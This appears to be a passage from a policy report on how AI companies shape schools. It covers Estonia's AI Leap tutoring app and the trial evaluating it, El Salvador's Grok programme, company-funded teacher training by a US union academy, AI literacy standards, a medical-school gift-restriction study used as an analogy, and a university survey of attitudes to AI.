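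All 154 of Estonia's upper secondary schools joined at once, so its results will include weak and reluctant schools. Greece chose 20 schools, most of them unusual. Visak said the foundation chose upper secondary schools because their flexible curriculum let it test and revise the programme faster, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

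Teachers got access before students. From August 2025, every upper secondary teacher could have free premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and schools set up learning groups in which teachers compared what worked in their subjects. The foundation planned part of this head start, and legal barriers caused the rest. OpenAI had announced that students in grades 10 and 11 would start by September 2025, but Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching, and the rules on minors' data were also an obstacle. After an amendment in December 2025 resolved this, students got access in late January 2026, nearly five months late.

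The delay gave teachers a school term to learn the tools before their pupils had them. It also meant legislators had to approve the use of AI in lessons, a step that no one takes when a school district accepts a supplier's standard terms.

### An app that answers with questions

The pupils' app, Iti, is a version of ChatGPT that the foundation built with OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu. If a student requests an essay about Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes it, while Iti first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, then tries to lead the student to an answer. Jaan Aru, the Tartu neuroscientist who leads the scientific team, explained the reasons for this design to Busson and Jolie (2026) in *Insights into Estonia's OpenAI rollout*, an episode of their education podcast.

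Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, and the developers test the app against them continuously. According to Apolitical, the criteria check, among other things, whether the app:

- helps a student plan the work
- prompts students to catch their own mistakes
- asks them to explain their reasoning
- reassures them that confusion is part of learning
- suggests ways to practise in a new setting.

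When the app does not meet the criteria, the developers adjust it. One round of testing would not be enough, because the same instructions can produce different behaviour after the supplier updates the underlying model. The criteria measure how the app behaves, not what pupils learn, so an assistant could meet all 19 with a pupil who types one-word replies and learns nothing.

Other, simpler rules require the app to answer only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and to keep its replies short. The foundation also insisted that OpenAI not train its models on the conversations, and that the app recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the student to Estonian support services. The ban on training depends on OpenAI keeping its word, but a customer can write most of the other rules itself as instructions.

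Instructions can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Estonian has only about a million speakers, so a model has much less Estonian text to learn from than English. It may write clumsy Estonian or explain the country's literature as a foreigner would. The foundation is working with the Estonian Language Institute to assess how well language models fit the country's language and culture, according to its press release in Õpetajate Leht, *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026). If a model does badly, Estonia can ask the supplier to improve it or switch to another model.

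That choice is more useful if a second supplier is already in place. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reported in autumn 2025 that AI Leap had reached deals with OpenAI and Google for adapted versions of their chatbots. By the following spring, most teachers who answered the programme's survey used ChatGPT, and a third also used Gemini. But the students' app runs on OpenAI's technology. Moving it to Gemini would mean rewriting and retesting the instructions, though Estonia would keep the criteria and the language tests.

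### How much teachers and pupils use it

By March 2026, about two months after the app opened to all students, 7,700 of the 20,000 eligible students (about 39 per cent) had activated accounts. Just under half of those, or fewer than one in five eligible students, used the app each week. In May OpenAI reported that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches" over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. Unless the number of student accounts had nearly tripled in two months, OpenAI was counting all eligible students, whether or not they had accounts.

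Teachers have taken up the tools faster. The share who had activated premium accounts rose from 59 per cent in December 2025 to 71 per cent in March 2026, and weekly users rose from 1,456 to 3,523. The March figures don't quite match, since 71 per cent of 4,900 teachers is about 3,480, fewer than the number of weekly users. The programme may have used different totals for the two figures, or counted people twice if they use both chatbots.

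In the Estonian programme's survey, 794 of 828 teachers used AI for work. The 723 who estimated their time savings reported an average of 1.8 hours a week, well below the five hours that OpenAI reported from Slovak educators. Both figures are self-reported estimates from people who chose to answer, but the number of respondents is published for the Estonian one.

Student feedback has been mixed. About 900 students tried Iti between October and December 2025, and Apolitical reports that they liked its questions and valued the promise not to train on their chats. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* reports that 182 students in the first-year survey gave it an average of 3.07 out of 5 and a net promoter score of −27.5, meaning that the share unlikely to recommend it exceeded the share who would warmly recommend it by 27.5 percentage points. The 182 respondents were equal to only about 2 per cent of the students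 with accounts in March, and dissatisfied users may have been more likely to respond.

A low score doesn't prove that the app teaches badly. Students who want a finished essay will dislike a tool that asks what the essay is for, and some may learn more from it. But they can open ordinary ChatGPT in another tab and get the essay. Because pupils choose whether to use Iti, Estonia's instructions for how it behaves have the least effect on those who most want to avoid the work.

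Some of the low uptake was unrelated to how the app behaved. For Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a participant in AI Leap's student programme visited five upper secondary schools and interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers. The biggest surprise was the gap between schools, since in some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. Giving students free access from the same date was evidently not enough to give them all an equal start.

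Between March and May the programme also held discussions with 950 students at 18 schools. Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026) reports that the students most often said AI can't replace teachers and classmates. Young people want clear agreements about using AI, as the article's title states, and those have to come from schools and teachers, whatever the app's settings are.

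### The trial

Tartu is running a large randomised controlled trial with Stanford and OpenAI to find out how and under what conditions the app affects learning. The researchers combine standardised tests with students' chat logs, and track motivation, persistence, learning strategies and how well students manage their own study. They could use the logs to see, for example, whether students who improved had worked through the app's questions or had pushed it until it gave an answer.

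The national rollout makes the trial harder to design because a randomised trial needs a comparison group, and AI Leap promised every student the same access from the start. The researchers can still randomise something else, such as which students are encouraged to use the app or which version they get. That would show whether one way of using the app is better than another, but it would be weaker evidence on whether students learn more with the app than without it.

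Low use makes an app's effect hard to detect, even in a pilot with 20,000 students. Suppose, hypothetically, that the app raises the scores of weekly users by 0.2 standard deviations and does nothing for anyone else. If 19 per cent of students use it weekly, the average gain across all students is 0.19 × 0.2, or 0.038 standard deviations. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 divided by the square of the effect, which here is about 11,000 students, so two groups would need more students than the pilot has. Researchers can reduce the number by accounting for earlier test scores, but assigning whole schools instead of individual students raises it.

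If the trial finds no average effect, the app may not help, or too few students may have used it. Comparing heavy users with light ones would not show which explanation is right, because students who choose a demanding tutor are probably more motivated to begin with.

OpenAI is taking part in the study of its own product, and researchers at Tartu who helped design the app are also evaluating it. Yet in its November 2026 report on education, OpenAI advised governments to commission independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto. Estonia's trial meets that standard only if the Tartu researchers can publish an unwelcome result without OpenAI's agreement.

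Apolitical expected findings before the end of 2026. OpenAI's November report contained no results on learning, and none appear to have come out by early December. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026) reports that when AI Leap's partners met at a Tallinn school that autumn, the larger changes in teaching were still to come. Aru said that learning takes time and that nobody can optimise it down to 15 or 30 minutes, which suggests that one spring of use would be too short a test. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* describes AI Leap as a three-year pilot, so later year groups could provide a longer test.

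### Beyond the upper secondary schools

The programme expanded before those results arrived. In autumn 2026 it began to take in vocational schools and basic schools, which teach children up to about 16. Visak told Õpetajate Leht (*Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi*, 2026) that he knew of no vocational school that had not asked to join. The foundation had held back a year earlier out of caution and because vocational schools had only recently moved to four-year courses with more general subjects. It scheduled training for their managers from September and monthly seminars for the leaders of the teachers' groups from November.

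Anneli Entson, who runs a vocational school in Pärnu, said her teachers already used AI, but unevenly, and must not feel forced to use it. Her school was merging with an adult upper secondary school that had been in the programme for a year, so her teachers would have colleagues with some experience.

Basic-school pupils do not have Iti yet. The foundation is training their teachers first, which some people consider too hesitant. Visak acknowledged that these pupils already use AI on a massive scale. Until they have a school version, the chatbots they use follow the supplier's instructions, and the only Estonian influence comes from teachers and parents. But giving younger children the app before anyone knows whether it helps older ones would also be risky.

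The plan has also shifted towards teachers. In March 2025, Eurydice reported plans to include 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers in the first year and a further 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers in 2026. By May 2026, according to Euronews (2026), the two-year target was 48,000 students and 6,700 teachers, which is 10,000 fewer students and 1,700 more teachers than first planned.

### What the ethics centre warned about

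The foundation commissioned a risk assessment from the Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu, which worked on it from January to June 2026. Margit Sutrop, a professor of practical philosophy, and Katrin Laas-Mikko, a specialist in AI ethics, led a group that included researchers from the technology company Cybernetica and a legal officer from the European Commission's AI Office. The group studied documents, interviewed people in the programme and identified 12 risks. AI Leap summarises the risks on its website and describes them as scenarios that will not necessarily come true.

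The app could undermine honest assessment, weaken the relationship between teacher and student, or add to teachers' workload. Schools might also be unable to meet their legal duties for software they don't control, as the Austrian school was with Microsoft's cookies. The risks that matter most for a supplier's long-run influence concern values, cost and dependence.

An app that an outside company controls may convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. For example, a student might ask how Estonia became part of the Soviet Union in 1940. Estonia regards this as an illegal occupation, while Russian officials have described it as lawful. A model may answer well today but give the two accounts equal weight after an update, even if no one in Estonia changed a setting. Chatbots have shifted people's opinions in experiments, so such a change could affect what students believe.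 Estonia could keep a list of such questions and repeat them after each update, but this would miss subtler changes, such as in which examples the assistant tends to choose.

The app could become a burden on the state budget if the supplier raises its price, or through the planned expansion alone. At the pilot's €160 a head, a year of the programme for 48,000 students and 6,700 teachers would cost about €8.8 million. If private donors kept their share at €2 million, the state would pay €6.8 million instead of €2 million. The real bill may well be lower, because the foundation has already paid for much of the app's design.

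The service could fail and interrupt teaching, and the foundation's press release lists reliance on outside providers among the risks. The ethics centre also sees a risk in the alternative of an Estonian app on Estonian servers, because it might be lower in quality and less secure than one based on a foreign cloud service. Estonia has under 1.4 million people and can't match the spending of a large AI company, and students who already find Iti frustrating would quickly abandon a weaker version.

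Estonia can reduce its dependence without building its own model. The 19 criteria, the language tests and the teachers' training would carry over to another supplier's model, and a ministry that owns them can compare suppliers by its own standards. Owning them doesn't protect the ministry if all the good suppliers raise their prices at once.

The centre's main conclusion is that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational goals guide the technology. It recommends judging the app by whether it supports deep learning, students' all-round development and teachers' professionalism, and regularly reassessing the risks and the programme's real effects. By these criteria, the number of accounts would not be a measure of success. Apolitical reports that the programme is not trying to increase use for its own sake, which fits the recommendation, though the app can't support much learning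 if few students use it.

The foundation published the findings in September and said it was already working on several of the risks. In its press release, it cited the teaching principles it had developed with Estonian researchers, the training and materials for teachers, and the tests with the language institute. Visak added that teachers, students and parents should know enough to decide when not to use AI. The measures it cited address teaching and language, but the press release includes none for a price rise or the loss of a supplier, the risks the foundation has the least power to address alone.

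### Grok in El Salvador

In December 2025 xAI and the government of Salvadoran President Nayib Bukele announced what xAI called the world's first nationwide AI education programme, ten months after OpenAI had announced its own "world-first" in Estonia. The programme is meant to reach more than a million pupils within two years and includes tutoring that follows the national curriculum and adapts to each pupil's pace. The two sides said they would work together on methods, datasets and frameworks for responsible use in classrooms. They committed to a million pupils before settling these rules, whereas Estonian students did not get access until a law had passed and the app had been tested.

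Grok's record shows why the order matters. In May 2025 Grok's account on X, the social network, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system instructions, and then began publishing those instructions. In July the same account praised Hitler, and xAI apologised and again blamed a change, this time to the instructions and code around the model. In both cases, by xAI's own account, a small change to instructions or code that only the supplier controls altered what the chatbot told the public within hours.

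A school version could behave quite differently, since Grok on X reads and answers social media posts and a tutor would not. Publishing the instructions also lets outsiders check one part of what shapes its behaviour, which most suppliers keep hidden. But xAI's problems continued. Within weeks of the announcement, users were getting Grok to make sexualised images of real people, some of whom appeared to be minors, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it.

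A year into the two-year plan, neither El Salvador nor xAI appears to have published a count of pupils using Grok, the instructions for a school version or the results of any tests. El Salvador could still set its own criteria and require xAI to meet them before Grok reaches classrooms. That would be harder there than in Estonia, which had 154 schools to prepare in its first year and researchers who could write the tests. Emanuele Bardone, an academic at the University of Tartu, doubts that other countries can easily copy Estonia's approach (*Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*, *Education Technology Society* podcast).

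El Salvador also has a stronger case for moving quickly, if its pupils have less access to good teaching than Estonia's do. A patient AI tutor could do more for a child in a rural school with few teachers than for a student in Tallinn. But that child would have fewer adults nearby to notice if the tutor's answers changed.

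## Company influence on curricula and teacher training

In Estonia and El Salvador, teachers make the final decisions about how pupils use a classroom assistant. AI companies can influence those decisions by shaping what teachers learn about AI. The companies pay for training, issue certificates, supply lesson materials and help write the standards that define AI literacy (the knowledge and skills needed to use, judge and question AI systems). These activities can reach schools that have never bought a chatbot.

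### A union academy with three company funders

The National Academy for AI Instruction, whose privacy standard Microsoft signed in 2026, mainly provides training. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) launched it in July 2025 with its largest affiliate, New York City's United Federation of Teachers (UFT). Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised it $23 million over five years. *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025) reports that Microsoft promised $12.5 million of this, OpenAI $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000.

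The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers in that time, about a tenth of all American teachers. The companies' combined funding comes to $57.50 per teacher, or about $4.6 million a year in total. That is roughly a third of what California State University alone pays OpenAI each year.

The cash can pay for lessons about any company's product, but OpenAI's technical help favours its own. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) promises course developers early access to its technology and credits for building classroom tools on its models. OpenAI's engineers will also help connect AI tools to the academy's learning platform and to schools' own systems. Teachers would have to adapt tools built this way to use them with another company's model.

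The unions set terms to keep the funders out of the teaching. Educators design and lead the sessions, which must include tools from several companies, and the unions own the materials. In a resolution, the AFT promises educators strong representation on the academy's decision-making bodies and commits to finding sustainable funding. The board also includes Roy Bahat, an AFT member who first proposed the academy and who runs the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta.

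In May 2026 the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). She negotiated the arrangement, so she has some interest in defending it. Naria Santa Lucia, a general manager at Microsoft, had told EdTech Magazine (2025) that "we're developing" an AI literacy track for teachers. By "we" she may have meant the whole partnership, but the remark leaves some doubt about how separate the funders were from that work when it began.

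### What the academy teaches, and to how many

The first sessions focused on products. UFT's *AI academy launches* describes workshops in the summer of 2025 that introduced Microsoft's Copilot and the school assistants MagicSchool and Khanmigo. A Microsoft product manager told teachers that prompt-writing skills carry over to any platform, and the unions said they endorsed no tool. In San Antonio that September, about 50 teachers spent three hours making lesson plans with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and two school tools. They watched AI grade classwork instantly, and one asked whether it would replace teachers.

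The range of courses has widened since then. UFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction* lists more than 20 sessions that count towards New York's required professional training for teachers. Topics include AI basics and work with English learners and special education. One session covers "cognitive offloading", the habit of handing one's thinking to a machine. Teachers can also earn badges in subjects such as prompt writing, ethics and critical thinking.

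The training does not turn every teacher into an enthusiast. At a workshop in May 2026, teachers liked AI for planning lessons but worried that it would weaken pupils' thinking, according to Shen (2026), in *Will AI Help or Overwhelm Students?*

Neither union appears to have published a count of teachers trained. In September 2026, the page *National Academy for AI Instruction* on Share My Lesson, the AFT's site for teaching materials, still gave only the target of 400,000. To reach it, the academy would have to train 80,000 teachers a year, which would take 1,600 sessions the size of the one in San Antonio. It will therefore depend on online courses and on coaches who pass the material on. The UFT planned to send its own coaches into more than 200 New York schools.

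### Why the union took the money

The unions argue that teachers can't wait. By autumn 2024, 48 per cent of American school districts had trained teachers to use AI, up from 23 per cent a year earlier, according to a survey by the research organisation RAND reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* (Klein, 2025). By the following summer, six in ten educators used an AI tool, according to a Gallup survey that OpenAI cited. Many had therefore started without instruction from their employer.

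Weingarten also argued that public budgets would not pay. "There is no one else who is helping us with this," she told Gecker, adding that the union had approached the companies first. The federal government was urging technology companies to cover the cost, and more than 100 had signed up by October 2025. Some public money does exist. THE Journal's *NAAIC Expands AI Workforce Development Efforts to High Schools* (2026) describes a consortium of community colleges, funded by the National Science Foundation, that is extending its AI programme to high schools. But the programme focuses on preparing people for work and is not a substitute for training 400,000 schoolteachers.

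On 17 September 2025, representatives of the Los Angeles and San Francisco teachers' unions voted to oppose the AFT's acceptance of the $23 million. A resolution on the website of CFT, the AFT's Californian affiliate, calls the money a "massive conflict of interest". It argues that the AFT cannot credibly help members keep untested AI out of their classrooms, or stop employers from replacing staff with AI, while AI companies pay for the union's academy. Critics also complain about secrecy. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), compiled on a campus labour blog, found no public account of the "labor summits" that Microsoft was to host in the winter of 2023–24, or of who paid for union leaders to attend.

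The conflict of interest is real, but so far the money has not made the union compliant. Ten months after launching the academy, the AFT called for a ban on AI tools for elementary school pupils and on companion chatbots for under-16s. It also wanted a tax on large technology companies and asked the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers, which would compete with the academy's. *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the union was also wary of AI at its July convention.

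The union's proposals mostly restrict pupils, however. They leave teachers free to use AI for planning and paperwork, which most of the academy's training covers and products such as ChatGPT for Teachers support. If the funding does influence the union, the influence is most likely to show in this freedom for teachers, because the AFT can be strict about children's use without reducing its funders' access to teachers. But the union may focus on pupils simply because the evidence of harm to children worries teachers more than the effect of AI on their own paperwork.

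### What a seat at the table produced

The best evidence that involvement gives teachers influence is the agreement that Weingarten and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed on 7 September 2026. Besides protecting pupils' data, it affects what the academy teaches. Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's terms, teachers must learn that they may not use AI for:

- grading without human review
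- automated decisions about discipline
- automated placement of pupils in courses, ability groups or special education
- psychological assessment of pupils or staff
- surveillance to predict behaviour.

A year earlier, the San Antonio teachers had been marvelling at instant grading.

Within 12 months, Microsoft must also pay for a peer-reviewed study of how well AI products used in schools serve different groups of pupils. The study covers fairness and accessibility but need not measure whether pupils learn more with the products. The academy or a university chooses the researchers, and Microsoft may not edit, delay or suppress their findings. Outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers in Estonia's trial have the same freedom.

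The agreement lasts two years, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice. Its protections apply in a district only after the district has written them into its own contract (Fortune, 2026). Any American school has been able to ask for these protections in its contract since November, according to Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*. Anthropic signed on 9 November, and AFT (2026) expects its terms to cover thousands of schools.

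The academy now enforces a standard on its own funders, including Microsoft, which accounts for over half of the academy's promised funding. The academy can expel Microsoft from the standard for a serious breach, but it must first consult senior people at the company, and it cannot expel Microsoft merely because a repair is unfinished. It must normally show Microsoft any public statement about an expulsion five working days in advance. Such clauses are common in commercial contracts, but they give an academy that depends on Microsoft's money several reasons to settle disputes quietly.

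Josh Golin of Fairplay praised the privacy terms of the AFT/UFT deal with Microsoft but said the deal avoided the most important question, whether pupils should use AI products at school at all. His group wants a five-year pause, according to *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (Verghese, 2026). Golin also argued that schools cannot enforce such contracts and that regulators should.

New York City has partly answered Golin's question by banning pupils from using AI for a year in elementary, middle and most high schools. UFT president Michael Mulgrew supports the ban. Sparks (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that he wants teachers already trained in AI to examine the materials before the city considers lifting the ban. Teachers trained at an academy that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic fund could therefore help decide when those companies'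 products return to the city's classrooms. Their training would probably make them better judges than untrained teachers, but it might also make them more likely to favour the products.

### Kazakhstan's 84,000

Kazakhstan trained its teachers much faster. OpenAI reported that 84,000 educators there completed what it calls "AI-readiness training", but not how long the training lasted, who wrote it or whether participants had to pass a test. Nine in ten of the educators surveyed found ChatGPT Edu useful for work, but OpenAI did not say how many answered.

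If all 44,000 active users had taken the training, 52 per cent of those trained went on to use the product in the first month. That would be a good result for a software launch, but it gives an education ministry little evidence of whether teachers learned to recognise a wrong answer or judge when a pupil should work without help.

The American academy has to attract volunteers and show them several companies' tools. In Kazakhstan, the training came with one company's product, ChatGPT, so learning about AI probably meant much the same as learning to use it. Estonia gave its teachers Gemini as well as ChatGPT.

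### Certificates, and what their courses cover

An organization that issues certificates helps define what counts as competence. OpenAI Academy, the company's training site, introduced a learning path for educators in September 2026, with badges for those who pass its assessments. *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026) reports that over 1,600 teachers and administrators had attended its workshops in eight American cities. OpenAI is also training the staff of schools and community groups to teach its curriculum, so a teacher may learn OpenAI's material from a trusted colleague. These trainers must complete a course and pass an assessment before they lead a session.

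OpenAI's agreements with countries also include certificates, which the company presents as a clear signal to employers. As long as the certificates are optional, a teacher who dislikes the course can ignore it. If a ministry counted the certificates towards promotion, the supplier's idea of a competent teacher would become part of the state's personnel rules, and later governments would have to replace it before they could easily change supplier.

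Other companies offer teacher training through a public institution or a union. Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, launched a free 12-hour course for teachers in October 2026 with the University of Missouri–St. Louis, which hosts it. Microsoft gave the largest teachers' union, the National Education Association, $325,000 to develop short online certificates for at least 10,000 members, which is at most $32.50 per member. Daaiyah Bilal of the union said the union was very mindful of what a technology company stands to gain from such training.

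The topics a course omits can matter as much as who pays for it. The table compares three courses by the titles of their modules, sessions or chapters. Google AI Essentials is a general certificate course that Google launched in 2024. Elements of AI is a free course that the University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a Finnish technology consultancy, launched in 2018. It is independent of the chatbot companies, but not of industry. The union academy falls between the two in independence, because AI companies pay for it but teachers design it.

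| Topic | Google AI Essentials | Union academy | Elements of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Introductory module | "AI Basics for Educators" | First chapter |
| How the systems work | Part of the introduction | No separate session listed | Four chapters, on search, probability, machine learning and neural networks |
| Writing prompts | One module | Badge in prompts for lesson design | None |
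| Using AI for everyday work | One module on productivity | Sessions on English learners and special education | None |
| Bias and other harms | One module on responsible use | Badges in ethics, safety and equity | Final chapter on implications |
| Effect on the user's own thinking | No separate module | Session on cognitive offloading | No separate chapter |
| Comparing suppliers, prices and contracts | No separate module | No session listed | No separate chapter |

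Google's course mostly teaches how to use AI well, and a learner could finish it without a clear idea of how a model learns from data. Elements of AI explains the methods in some depth, but it came out before ChatGPT and does not help teachers whose pupils hand in essays written by a chatbot. The academy's teachers added the effect of AI on pupils' thinking, which the other two courses lack and which is probably the most important topic for a school. This is some evidence that teachers' control over the academy's curriculum makes a difference.

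None of the three has a unit on whether to buy a product, from whom and on what terms. School boards make that decision in the United States, and the National School Boards Association (NSBA) offers their members a certificate that includes courses on writing AI policy and protecting pupils' privacy. Teachers need to know some of this too. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers and promised to handle student data in line with federal privacy law. In August it clarified that teachers who upload pupils' work might still break that law unless their district has approved it.

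### Lesson materials

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, and the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing charity, publish free lessons called Experience AI. The first set, from 2023, has six lessons for pupils aged about 11 to 14. They cover what AI is, how computers learn from data, how biased data produces biased results, decision trees, building a model to solve a problem, and, in the last lesson, careers in AI and "model cards", which document what a model can do. Teachers get slides, worksheets and videos, and do not need to know the subject beforehand. In 2024 Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, gave $10 million to spread the lessons to more countries.

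This is the most benign form of company influence. The lessons teach ideas that apply to any company's system, and a charity with long experience of teaching computing helped write them. Few teachers could have produced anything comparable in their own time. The influence comes mostly from what the lessons emphasise. A pupil who has six lessons on AI spends them on how it works, where it goes wrong and who gets to build it. Other subjects would have to cover how much power a few companies should have over it, or whether a school should use it at all.

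Google.org also pays to spread courses that Google wrote. In September 2026 it committed $4 million to Digital Promise, an education non-profit, to bring the Google AI Educator Series to teachers and university staff (Johnson, 2026, *Expanding free AI training for educators*). A school that receives the course through Digital Promise may see it as the non-profit's recommendation.

The union's agreement with Microsoft also requires the company to write a plain-language guide to its AI products for schools and a list of common questions and answers within 90 days, and to offer webinars about the products. The academy can comment on the drafts, and Microsoft must consider its comments in good faith, but Microsoft decides the final wording. Families will benefit from a clear account of what a product does and which settings are on, though it is unlikely to include reasons for choosing another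 product.

### Who writes the standard for AI literacy

A standard has wider influence than any single course because courses, textbooks and tests all draw on it. In May 2025 the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. An international group of experts worked on it with support from Code.org, an American non-profit that promotes computer science in schools. Code.org's donors have included Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

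Public bodies led the work on the framework, with help from a non-profit that depends partly on technology companies. This gives the industry a place in the drafting that a teachers' union or parents' group would have to campaign for, though it does not show that any company chose the wording. Santa Lucia said that the academy's literacy track would use the framework. The OECD also plans to draw on it for a 2029 test of media and AI literacy in PISA, its international survey of 15-year-olds. Governments pay close attention to PISA rankings, so the framework's definition of literacy could influence what countries teach.

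The draft lists 22 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Although the framework has industry support, it does not only promote AI. It expects pupils to judge whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces, to decide whether to use AI at all based on the nature of the task, and to describe how much energy and natural resources AI systems consume.

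But the draft treats refusal as a choice about a particular task, as when a pupil decides to write a poem without help but use a chatbot for history homework. It has no separate competence for deciding, as a class or a citizen, that a school should not use a product, or for examining what the supplier gains from the school using it. The draft defines AI literacy as what people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI, and so takes that world largely as given. This is a reasonable starting point for teaching children who already use chatbots, but it also benefits the companies that sell them.

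In Slovakia, a team in the education ministry used an OpenAI tool to draft new professional standards for teachers, bringing a supplier much closer to the state's own standards.

### What happened when medical schools refused gifts

No study has followed teachers for years after company-funded training. Medicine offers the closest evidence, because drug companies long gave medical students meals, textbooks and other gifts, and some medical schools restricted these gifts. King, Essick and colleagues (2013), in *Medical School Gift Restriction Policies and Physician Prescribing of Newly Marketed Psychotropic Medications*, examined 14 American schools that had restricted gifts by 2004 and looked at what their graduates prescribed as practising doctors in 2008 and 2009.

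The study is quasi-experimental, meaning that it compared groups created by policy rather than by random assignment. It used a method called difference-in-differences. The researchers measured the change between doctors who studied at these schools before the restriction and those who studied there after it, then subtracted the change over the same years among graduates of similar schools without a restriction. The result is an estimate of the restriction's effect, provided that the two groups of schools would otherwise have changed in the same way.

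The study measured how often doctors prescribed each of three newly marketed psychiatric drugs instead of an older drug of the same type. An odds ratio below 1 means that graduates who had studied under a restriction were less likely to choose the new drug.

| New drug | Type | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisdexamfetamine | Stimulant | 0.44 | 0.22 to 0.88 |
| Paliperidone | Antipsychotic | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.85 |
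| Desvenlafaxine | Antidepressant | 1.54 | 0.79 to 3.03 |

If doctors whose medical schools had no gift restriction chose the new stimulant for 10 patients in 100, an odds ratio of 0.44 would mean that doctors trained under a restriction chose it for about 5. For the antipsychotic, the number would fall from 10 to about 3. The effect was larger among graduates who had spent longer under a restriction or whose schools had stricter ones, which makes a chance result less likely. But the confidence intervals are wide, and there was no clear effect for the antidepressant. Schools that restricted gifts early may also have begun teaching students to be more sceptical of marketing in other ways.

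*Medical Students' Exposure to and Attitudes about the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Austad, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2011) reviewed 32 studies covering 9,850 students at 76 medical schools. Depending on the study, 40 to 100 per cent of students had had contact with the industry. In eight studies, students with more contact viewed the industry more favourably. It is uncertain whether contact caused these views, since students who like the industry may seek it out, but the pattern fits the prescribing results.

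There are good reasons to expect something similar in schools. Like doctors, teachers choose products for people who cannot easily judge the products themselves, and they meet the companies while they are learning. The nearest equivalent to a medical school is a university course for new teachers. *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (Klein, 2026) reports that most American programmes now include some instruction on AI. Suppliers that paid for these courses would reach trainees before they had any classroom experience to judge the training against.

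The differences are also large. A doctor picks a drug for each patient, while a school district often picks the chatbot. The academy shows teachers several companies' products, which should weaken any preference for one of them. But the training could still encourage the use of AI in general, which benefits all three funders. A study like King's that compared brands would miss this effect.

Increased AI use by teachers is also harder to call a harm. The three drugs in King's study were close chemical relatives of older, cheaper ones, so patients probably lost little when doctors prescribed them less. Teachers who use AI more because of a company's training may save hours of paperwork or may hand out weaker lessons, and usage figures alone would not distinguish the two. To repeat the study in schools, researchers would need the academy's records of who took which training, as well as records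 of which tools those teachers later used, which the suppliers mostly hold.

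## What students come to think of AI

Medical students who had more contact with drug companies tended to think better of them. University students and school pupils may never meet anyone from an AI company, but under an education agreement they can use its product every day. This could change their idea of what is normal in three ways. When a school hands out a chatbot, pupils may conclude that it is safe and that their teachers expect them to use it. Regular use may make AI feel ordinary. The chatbot's answers also contain views, including some about AI and the companies that make it.

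### California State's survey

The survey that CSU leaders cited when they renewed the OpenAI contract also covered attitudes. California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026) summarises the answers of 94,060 people, 80,626 of them students. The table adds several figures that NPR reported. A dash means neither source gives the figure.

| Share who agreed | Students | Faculty | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
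| Sceptical of AI's benefit to education | 65% | 59% | — |
| AI has had a positive effect on their own learning or work | 64% | 56% | 72% |
| AI has had a negative effect on it | 35% | 52% | — |
| AI can enhance creativity | 60% | 66% | 78% |
| Worried about AI's effect on creativity | 83% | 82% | About 80% |
| Worried about AI's effect on job security | 82% | 78% | 74% |
| AI will become essential to most professions | 69% | 78% | 82% |

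Since 65 per cent of students were sceptical and 64 per cent reported a benefit, at least 29 per cent must have held both views. A student may find, for example, that a chatbot explains statistics well and still suspect that classmates use it to avoid learning the subject. Both sides of the renewal dispute could therefore quote the survey accurately.

The 64 per cent figure measures students' beliefs rather than their learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) warns that such beliefs may not match real effects. It cites a study of experienced programmers who thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, although it had slowed them by 19 per cent.

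The CSU survey also can't show whether the licence changed anyone's view of AI. CSU ran it in autumn 2025, after the rollout had begun, so there is no baseline. There was also no comparison group of similar universities without a licence, and most students who used ChatGPT had the free version. Only about 17 per cent of CSU's students responded.

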